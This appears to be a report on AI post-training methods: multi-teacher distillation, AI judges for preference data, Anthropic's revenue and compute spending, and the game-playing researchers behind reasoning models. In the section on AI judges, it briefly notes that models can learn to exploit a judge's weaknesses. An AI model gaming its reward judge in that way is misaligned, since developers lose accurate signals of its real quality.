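A student that only imitates its teachers is unlikely to surpass them. MiMo-V2-Flash therefore adds the ordinary outcome-based advantage, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the advantage above. This also rewards the student for correct answers to which its teacher assigns low probability.

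### Why the method suits large organisations

Ma and colleagues argue that this arrangement lets each team work independently. The mathematics team can change its rewards or algorithm without affecting the software team, and if a team's run fails, only that team has to start again. In a joint run, one team's change forces everyone to restart. DeepSeek had already divided the data and reward design for R1 among groups for code, mathematics and other tasks, so the method fits how such companies were organised.

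The teams still need to agree on a starting point. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics but came from a different training run. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.6%, below its 54.5% before distillation, and in a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens it fell to 0.4%. The student's text was too different from what the outside teacher would write, so most of the feedback was negative and gave little guidance.

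MOPD was also compared with other ways of combining several skills in one 30-billion-parameter model. Scores in each domain were normalised so that 0 is the student's score before merging and 1 is the specialist's score.

| Method | AIME 2025 and 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 50.0 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
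| Specialist for each domain | 59.2 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 58.2 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 55.2 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs | 57.5 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 53.7 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.33 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 56.7 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
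| MOPD | 58.4 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

MOPD's reported lead over joint training on SWE-bench Verified is small, at eight tasks out of 500, each attempted once. MOPD also learned from far fewer attempts than joint training, but that comparison leaves out the 150,000 or more attempts used to train each teacher. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned fine-tuning on teachers' outputs matches MOPD, and in which merging parameters recovers most of the gains.

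This matters less for the organisational argument, because teams can also work separately if they combine specialists by fine-tuning on their outputs or merging their parameters. The important change is that teams train specialists separately and combine them later, though the best way to combine them is unsettled.

### Preference tuning becomes one specialist

Several developers adopted the pattern within the year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then combines them through on-policy distillation. The final model had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and DeepSeek computed the distillation loss over the full vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) starts with a general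 round of RLVR, then trains specialists and distils them repeatedly. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a smaller model for engineering work, merges four specialists.

In MiMo-V2-Flash, safety is one of the teachers' domains, along with mathematics, coding, search and others. General chat quality benefited less from distillation. On Arena-Hard, a later version of the ArenaHard test, no specialist was better than the student, so the best available teacher was an earlier version of the student. After distillation, the student's score on hard prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Over the same stage, its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1 on AIME 2025 and from 67.8 to 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified.

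One way to limit such losses is to use an earlier copy of the student as a teacher. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how the next version, MiMo-V2.5, uses a frozen copy this way on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. This serves much the same purpose as the drift penalty in RLHF, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

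In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an "alignment teacher" has the largest share of the distillation for the Super model, at 30%. Three teachers for images and video have 20% each, and a copy of the student has the remaining 10%. Training the teachers separately postpones the conflict between skills until the merge. Some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so developers still have to decide when to stop and which skill to favour.

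Another drawback of routing, as in Micius-Flash, is that each attempt gets feedback only from its assigned teacher. A coding request that also calls for caution or a clear explanation would go to the coding teacher, which may have had little training in either. All the teachers share the basic behavior of the fine-tuned model they start from, but distillation on that prompt would add nothing to that behavior.

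### From people's choices to written criteria

InstructGPT learned from rankings by about 40 contractors. In the later recipes, language models do most of the comparing, and people mainly write the standards those models apply.

The Tülu 3 pipeline collected four responses to each prompt from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on the four criteria. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen response with a lower average became the rejected one. The choice of judge hardly mattered, as the average score of the resulting models ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3 across five judges.

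DeepSeek took more precautions with R1. It prompted DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of responses by first writing its own answer, then looking for mistakes, and then considering whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times with the order shuffled, because models tend to favour responses in a particular position. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, which left 66,000 pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety model evaluated the reasoning as well as the answer. It was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

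MiMo-V2-Flash uses a judge's scores directly as the reward. The judge compares each response with a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Developers can change what the model is trained to do by editing the rubric, which is much quicker than collecting new preference comparisons. Some companies also write broader principles for their models' behaviour and use them in training.

The switch to AI judges makes preference data cheap but progress harder to measure. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use versions of GPT-4 as judges, and GPT-4o labelled Tülu 3's preference data. Some of the improvement on these benchmarks may therefore reflect closer agreement with one family of models about what makes a good answer. Models can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as the experiments with reasoning judges showed.

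### A smaller share, but a lasting one

Preference tuning has lost most of its share of post-training compute, though direct figures are scarce. Even for Tülu 3's smallest model, RLVR took 6.5 times as much GPU time as DPO, before developers began to scale RLVR up. Technical reports also devote less space to preference tuning. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists 320,000 tasks for training agents but covers rewards for helpfulness and safety in a few lines.

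Developers can train against reward models for only a limited time, even when they have plenty of prompts. When DeepSeek trained R1, it had about 78,000 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, nearly as many as the 88,000 or so for reasoning, but it stopped training against the reward models after 400 steps because continuing risked making the model worse. Verifiers stay reliable for much longer, so when companies multiplied their spending on reinforcement learning, most of the new compute could only go to tasks with checkable results. Preference tuning's share would have shrunk even if every developer had considered it as important as before.

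Preference tuning seems likely to stay in the pipeline because omitting it clearly hurts models. R1-Zero's poor chat scores are the extreme example, and the drop in MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing is a milder one. Xiaomi's later *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) includes specialist teachers for hard-to-verify tasks like these. Preference tuning's share of compute could grow again if developers found judges that stayed reliable over thousands of training steps.

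## How revenue from coding agents pays for capability training

Longer reinforcement learning runs need more chips. A growing part of the money for those chips comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and test software for customers.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Programs can test code, so reinforcement learning makes models better at writing it. Better agents finish longer tasks, which use more tokens, and business customers mostly pay by the token. Developers spend the income on more computing power and learn from customers' usage what to train on next. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

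| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on tests improves coding | Direct, from published training runs |
| Better agents complete longer tasks | Direct, from measures such as METR's time horizon |
| Longer tasks bring in more money | Good for Anthropic, though its accounts do not separate coding from other work |
| Income buys computing | Direct for computing as a whole, estimated for the part spent on training |
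| Usage shows what to train on next | Mostly inferred |

### Anthropic's accounts

The best source on revenue is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. It reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An amended filing later reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter.

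Most revenue figures made public before the filing were run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. With $5 billion in usage fees and $1 billion in monthly subscription fees, the run rate would be $77 billion.

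The first two figures below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the May figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The August figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the October figure in its second amendment, and Ehsan worked out the September figure from the same document.

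| Date (2026 unless stated) | Anthropic's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| First quarter | $30 billion |
| Late May | $47 billion |
| August | Over $65 billion |
| 30 September | About $71 billion |
| 31 October | About $81 billion |

Anthropic's accounts support the early figures. The company reported $4.7 billion in revenue for the first quarter, close to the roughly $4.4 billion it would have taken in if its annualized revenue had grown at a steady percentage rate from $9 billion to $30 billion over the quarter.

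Anthropic's revenue is harder to compare with that of other companies. Nearly half of it comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts everything customers pay there as revenue, including the cloud company's share, and Futurum Group warns that this makes Anthropic look larger than rivals that count only their own share. Nolan also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

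### How much of the income is for code

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, so they don't list Claude Code's revenue separately. Usage fees made up 83% of revenue in 2025 and 80% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's prospectus. Subscriptions, including those for business teams, made up the rest.

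SemiAnalysis estimates that coding accounts for more than 70% of API revenue at the frontier laboratories. Customers use the API to send requests from their own software to a model, and they pay for each token. One of the firm's analysts gave the figure as a share of run-rate revenue in a podcast recorded on 15 July 2026, which *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许) presents in Chinese translation. The figure probably comes from the firm's financial model, which *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) describes as built from the bottom up by product, price tier and type of customer.

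Anthropic's filings have since supported SemiAnalysis's totals, because $65 billion in August fits between the May and September figures. But the totals could be right even if the 70% estimate for coding is wrong, and nobody has published accounts that test it. If coding did bring in 70% of Anthropic's usage fees in the first half of 2026, that would be about $9 billion, or 56% of all revenue. The true share could be higher, because many people also use Claude Code through subscriptions.

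The filing offers some evidence on individual users. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, cost companies an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who did not use Claude Code. The top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. This compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average employee who did not use it, so the gap between typical members of the two groups must be smaller.

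Token prices would produce such a gap. Suppose a million tokens cost $10. A 500-token email would cost half a cent, while an agent that uses two million tokens to fix a bug would cost $20. The podcast's analysts mock companies that forbid their sales staff from writing emails with the most expensive models, because the saving is negligible.

Existing customers are also spending roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports this as net revenue retention of about 900%, which excludes individual subscribers. Over the same year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900. Agents taking on longer tasks could explain this growth, but so could companies giving the same agents to more employees.

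The figures for OpenAI are rougher. Brookhart and colleagues put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in early July. Anthropic's was then between $47 billion and $65 billion, which leaves $35 billion to $53 billion for OpenAI. According to the podcast, 40% of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers and 60% from businesses, so businesses would account for about $21 billion to $32 billion. That includes Codex and other business products. The analysts credit Codex and newer models with a recovery in which OpenAI was adding about as much revenue each month as Anthropic.

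### From income to training

Revenue can pay for training only if it exceeds the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models was −94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. The margin rose to 38% in 2025 and to the mid-60s by May 2026, which leaves about 65 cents of each dollar for training, salaries and everything else.

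Anthropic has used its revenue, and the investment its growth attracted, to secure more chips. In April 2026 it expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts. It also agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI notes is more than Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

How much of this computing goes to training is less clear. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion. If serving customers cost 35% of revenue, or about $4 billion, that left $1.6 billion for all training and research. By the same calculation, about $4 billion of the third quarter's computing bill of almost $10 billion would have gone to training and research. That spending would then have more than doubled as revenue grew.

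These figures leave about 28% of Anthropic's computing for all training in the second quarter and 41% in the third, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training alone takes 55% of computing at OpenAI and Anthropic. The 55% is a projection for the fourth quarter and includes OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's cost of serving customers may also be fees to cloud companies, which would leave more computing for training. Still, the gap is a reason to treat the 55% with caution.

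The podcast's analysts expect the leading laboratories to spend over $10 billion on reinforcement learning training environments in 2026. A single high-quality software task can cost more than $10,000, because an engineer may need a full day to design one that is hard and unambiguous.

Those prices also suggest that the last step of the loop is incomplete, since companies would have little reason to buy training tasks at $10,000 each if customers' work supplied them ready-made. A customer's request can show what people want from an agent, but it usually comes without the hidden tests or known solution needed to score the attempt. Cursor comes closest to closing this gap by training Composer in a copy of its own editor, but a realistic environment still needs tasks and a verifier.

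### What subscriptions reward

Consumer subscriptions give a developer different reasons to train a model. Someone on a $20 plan pays the same whether the model writes one email or works on a program all day, so extra work adds to the developer's costs but not to its income, which depends on how many people keep subscribing.

Most of those people cannot run tests on the advice or the letter they asked for. They judge it by whether they like it, much as InstructGPT's contractors did, so training the model towards preferred answers should help keep them as users. Reasoning training alone may not keep them, since people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some language tasks. No published figures connect preference tuning to subscription income, so this link is an inference from how the products make money.

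The incentive has been stronger at OpenAI. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe its revenue in May 2026 as skewed towards consumers, and say that free ChatGPT users cost it a lot of money. Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses. The 40 to 60 split reported two months later suggests that OpenAI was also shifting towards business revenue, although consumers still brought in billions of dollars.

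The two kinds of income also overlap. In its filing, Anthropic calls its individual subscribers "prosumers", people who pay for AI tools to do knowledge work, and many are developers. A subscriber running Claude Code wants working software as much as a company does. Companies' employees also use the same models to write reports and answer questions, so Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep preference tuning too.

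### Discounted subscriptions

Heavy users pay much less with a subscription than they would at API prices. SemiAnalysis calculated that a $200 monthly plan from Anthropic buys about $8,000 of usage at API prices, and one from OpenAI buys about $12,000. On those plans, Anthropic breaks even if customers use 10% of their allowance on average, and OpenAI if they use 5.7%. The analysts are fairly sure that actual use is well above both levels, which would mean the plans lose money.

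The break-even points can also be used to check API profits. If Anthropic spends $200 to serve $800 of usage (10% of $8,000), each dollar of API usage costs it 25 cents. The same calculation for OpenAI gives 29 cents. API margins would then be 71 to 75%, which is still very profitable but below the 85% or more that the analysts also quote for Anthropic.

One reason to accept the losses is that developers who like a tool may persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic likewise records the computing costs of free use under sales and marketing. It charges large organisations by usage, without a fixed allowance, which the analysts say helped it make an operating profit in the second quarter. Some start-ups avoid the higher prices by buying several personal subscriptions on a company card.

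For the heaviest users, subscriptions therefore weaken the loop between agent revenue and capability training, because a better agent raises the cost of serving them but not the price they pay.

### Cheap open models

Prices could also fall because customers have other choices. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth at a fraction of the cost. They compared open and closed models in three periods, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. The time open models took to match the period's first leading closed model fell by about half from each period to the next. Three periods are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which benchmarks and models represent each period.

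Some effects already show up in Anthropic's accounts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. But Anthropic kept growing despite cheap open models, and its run rate rose by another $10 billion in October. Cloutier and colleagues also think the outlook for closed models is less gloomy than their main result might suggest.

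A shorter lead would give a closed developer less time to earn back the cost of each model. Azhar (2026) finds in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers would not necessarily leave if the company stopped releasing new models, since many switch to the latest version just because it is available. But competitors improve every few months, so a long pause in training would be commercially risky.

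In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester instead expects Anthropic to prioritise the efficiency of Claude Code over its capability in the near term, and notes that some organisations have already cut back because of usage costs. So far Anthropic has improved both. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also scored higher than Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own capability index.

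### Whether income covers the cost

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue almost covered its operating expenses, including training. Revenue was $33.2 billion and expenses were $34.5 billion, more than half of them for computing, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

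Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs more than computing under long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net losses come mostly from the rising value of notes that convert into shares, and have little to do with the cost of training.

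Anthropic's future commitments are a bigger concern. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of that by the end of September 2027, which its current income could just about cover if it had no other expenses. Another $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs much more revenue than its October run rate of $81 billion, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

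Investors are covering part of the risk. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 801 million new shares for sale, which at that price would raise about $66.5 billion before fees, a little less than the computing payments due by next September.

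Customers seem to have paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had therefore used $10 billion of investors' money, compared with about $38 billion in revenue since the start of 2023.

### Did revenue cause the shift?

Coding revenue cannot explain why companies began training reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, when Anthropic was still serving customers at a loss. OpenAI had finished its much larger training run for o3 by April 2025, and at the end of that year Anthropic was still spending more on computing than it earned. Investors must have paid for much of the early work, along with consumer subscriptions at OpenAI. The podcast's analysts also attribute Anthropic's position to heavy early investment in coding data, which means the company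 invested in code before code was profitable.

The case that revenue paid for training is stronger for the growth that followed. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly five times as high. Without that revenue, the company would have needed far more money from investors, who might have been less willing to provide it.

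Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI depended less on coding than Anthropic did, so large consumer revenue and investment can evidently support rapid growth in computing spending too.

Google could afford chips without revenue from coding agents. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 its models seemed to trail OpenAI's and Anthropic's at agentic coding. The podcast's analysts blame long contracts under which Google rented out its chips with no way to reclaim them for its own training. If they are right, money matters less than how much computing power a company devotes to training.

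Developers also want coding agents for their own research. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In the amended filing, Anthropic warns that AI may soon accelerate its progress enough to meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. So Anthropic would have had a strong reason to train models to program even if coding had never become its main source of income.

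## The game-playing and deep reinforcement learning researchers who led reasoning models

OpenAI invested in large reinforcement learning runs well before revenue from coding agents could pay for them. Many of the people behind that decision had already seen the method beat experts at games. Deep reinforcement learning, the version that uses neural networks, produced some of the most famous AI results of the 2010s. Google DeepMind used it for AlphaGo, which beat top professionals at Go, for MuZero, which learned games without being given their rules, and for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI used it for the team video game Dota 2 and for a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube.

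| Researcher | Earlier work | What came next | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | Dota 2 | Research leader on o1 | Chief scientist, OpenAI |
| Szymon Sidor | Dota 2 | Research leader on o1 | OpenAI |
| Jerry Tworek | Robot hand | Overall research leader on o1 | Founder, Core Automation |
| Noam Brown | Poker, Diplomacy | Foundational contributor to o1 | OpenAI, on multi-agent systems |
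| Julian Schrittwieser | AlphaGo, MuZero | Joined Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Igor Babuschkin | AlphaStar | Co-founded xAI in 2023 | An investment firm, since leaving xAI in August 2025 |
| David Silver | AlphaGo, AlphaStar | Left DeepMind | Founder, Ineffable Intelligence |
| Ioannis Antonoglou | AlphaGo, MuZero | Left DeepMind | Co-founder, Reflection AI |

The link between games and reasoning models is easiest to check at OpenAI, which published a list of o1's contributors. Much less is public about what Schrittwieser did for Claude or Babuschkin for Grok.

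### The names on o1's list

OpenAI lists seven leaders of the reasoning research: Pachocki, Tworek, Sidor, Wojciech Zaremba, Mark Chen, Liam Fedus and Lukasz Kaiser. The first four came from OpenAI's older reinforcement learning projects, including Zaremba, who had led the robotics team. Chen had worked on image and code models. Fedus and Kaiser had worked on language models at Google, where Kaiser co-invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

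The overlap extends well beyond the leaders. At least seven people on the o1 list co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on Dota 2 and six co-wrote its Rubik's Cube paper, though some are listed as executives. Brown is one of 21 "foundational contributors", and Adam Lerer and Alexander Wei, who worked with Brown on the Diplomacy program, are listed further down.

Part of this overlap probably reflects seniority. OpenAI was a small company in 2019, and Dota and robotics were two of its largest projects, so people who stayed until 2024 had likely worked on one of them and become more senior since. The foundational contributors are also a more mixed group, including Jason Wei, who had shown at Google that prompting a language model to write out its steps improves its answers, and Daniel Selsam, who had worked on automated theorem proving.

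In *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credits Pachocki and Sidor with leading GPT-4's pretraining as well as scaling up reinforcement learning for Dota. He says the two drove the initial ideas behind the reasoning work together with Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever co-wrote both the first AlphaGo paper and the Dota paper, and now works at Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded.

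### What 20 seconds of thought was worth in poker

Brown's main contribution was an idea from poker. In 2015, his group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four professionals to 80,000 hands. Its program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026). Until then, research groups had mostly competed by building bigger models. Brown wondered whether the program was losing because it didn't spend time computing before each move.

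In a TED talk transcribed by VoiceTube, Brown says that in experiments, letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the method the poker program Libratus used to work out its strategy during play. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to solve in advance. Libratus therefore first solved a simplified game, for example one with only a few bet sizes, to get a rough strategy called a blueprint. During a hand, it solved a more detailed version of the situation it had reached and fitted the result into the blueprint. Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017.

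How much training a search can replace depends on the game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Ten times as much training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, cutting the search from 512 positions to one would take about

$$10^{\log 512 / \log 15} \approx 200$$

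times as much training. That is a large saving, but nowhere near the poker figure. Poker probably gained more because the blueprint left out so much detail that real-time thinking had more to correct.

Jones explains that the trade is possible because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. However, the program has to repeat the search at every move. Jones credits Jared Kaplan with suggesting the experiment. Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic and in 2026 published the company's pretraining losses.

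### Bringing the idea to language models

In February 2023, when Brown still worked at Meta, language models used roughly the same small amount of compute on every token, however hard the question was. In Imbue's podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown said that a truly general way to use extra compute while answering could bring huge gains. The existing methods were limited. Generating many solutions and taking the most common answer raised the score of Google's Minerva model on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gain levelled off before 100 solutions.

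Brown had expected a general method to take a long time. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he recalls a meal in late 2021 at which Sutskever agreed that language models needed such a method but thought it might not be so hard. Brown says Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for language models. Many researchers there saw it mainly as a way to learn more from limited data. Brown separately argued for giving models more time to think, and he kept doing so after joining the company. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls that Brown repeatedly asked why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the model improved each time they tried it.

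### What the Dota project contributed

Pachocki and Sidor knew how to run reinforcement learning at a very large scale. Altman writes that when the conventional wisdom was that reinforcement learning didn't scale, they scaled it up as a baseline to see where it would break. Their Dota program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. According to OpenAI's paper on the project, updating the network took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. That is nearly 13 times what InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage took three years later.

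Much of the Dota team's method resembles how coding agents are trained today. The team used PPO, as InstructGPT's developers did later. PPO is a policy-gradient method, a type that directly makes successful actions more likely. The team also used separate groups of machines to play games and to update the network, as asynchronous agent training does now.

Games also come with exact rewards, because the rules determine who won. Brown looks for the same property in other problems and calls it a gap between generating and verifying. A Sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check, as are many problems in mathematics and programming. But a Dota match lasts tens of minutes, so OpenAI rewarded the program not only for winning but also for things like earning gold and killing opponents, much as researchers now give partial credit on tasks that a model never completes.

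These researchers' most important contribution was probably their willingness to commit compute to reasoning. By October or November 2023, Brown was convinced that the reasoning work would succeed. OpenAI had far fewer chips then, so scaling up the work meant taking compute from other projects, and colleagues disagreed about whether it deserved so much. One researcher who left before o1's release later told Brown that the project had seemed overrated at the time. In *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, 许 reports a similar account from Tworek, who credits Pachocki and other leaders with committing compute at the decisive moments.

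All of these accounts come from people who backed reasoning and turned out to be right, and nobody interviews the advocates of the projects that lost their computer chips. The accounts are still good evidence that OpenAI's leaders chose to scale up reasoning when the early results had not convinced everyone.

### What stayed behind

Some of the ideas most closely associated with game-playing programs had little or no part in the reasoning models that followed.

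#### Self-play

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself, so it always had an equally strong opponent to practise against. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this kind of training, called self-play, moves towards a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. Brown points out that this guarantee doesn't hold outside such games, and he expects self-play to produce strange behaviour in subjects like mathematics. For example, a model rewarded for setting problems that its copy can't solve could win by writing problems that make no sense.

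Developers of reasoning models therefore have to find, build or buy their problems, an expense the AlphaZero team never had.

#### Learning from scratch

AlphaGo started by imitating human games. AlphaZero used no human games and became stronger, and Libratus also learned without human data. According to Brown, many researchers came to see human data as a kind of impurity, and their focus on learning from scratch led them to overlook what large-scale pretraining could do.

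Reasoning models depend on human data. Brown thinks reasoning training on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. Unlike AlphaZero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero started from a base model that had learned mostly from text written by people.

#### Tree search

AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations, mostly the promising ones. It needed this search to beat the best players. Brown says AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably weaker than top professionals when it had to play instantly.

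However, a search method built for one game may not work in another. Brown and Sandholm show why with a small game in which only the first player sees how a coin lands. That player can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents for heads or losing 50 cents for tails, or let the second player guess how it landed. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and gains a dollar if it is wrong. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. If selling instead loses 50 cents for heads and gains 50 cents for tails, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same. In poker, likewise, the best play in one situation depends on what players could have gained in others, whereas a Go program can search from the current position without this problem.

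Language is also harder to search than Go, because a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every step. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported trying Monte Carlo tree search without success. It had to limit how many continuations the search could explore, which tended to leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions. It also struggled to train a model that could judge unfinished solutions well enough to guide the search.

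Tree search did work for AlphaProof, a system that helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language, so software could check every step and signal errors to the search.

o1 explores alternatives in its text instead. Brown and colleagues had discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and try another approach, and then found that it started doing so once they let it think for longer. The model can abandon an idea halfway through and start again without a separate program to manage the branches. This is less systematic than a tree search, but it works for any problem that a model can write about.

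### OpenAI's mathematics group

Other people at OpenAI besides the game researchers were also working on reasoning. Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and others had been teaching language models mathematics since at least 2021, when they released the GSM8K set of school math problems. They trained a model to judge whether a solution was correct, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one this model rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Brown later argued for the same kind of trade, in which a model thinks more instead of being made larger.

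*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, took the idea further by comparing two ways to train the judge. Outcome supervision trains the judge only on whether the final answer was right. Process supervision trains it on whether each step was right, so people had to label about 800,000 steps. The judge then scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with five steps at 95% each would score $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, and lowering one of those steps to 20% would cut the score to about 0.16.

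The researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and picked one by each method.

| How the answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Judge trained on outcomes | 72.4% |
| Judge trained on steps | 78.2% |

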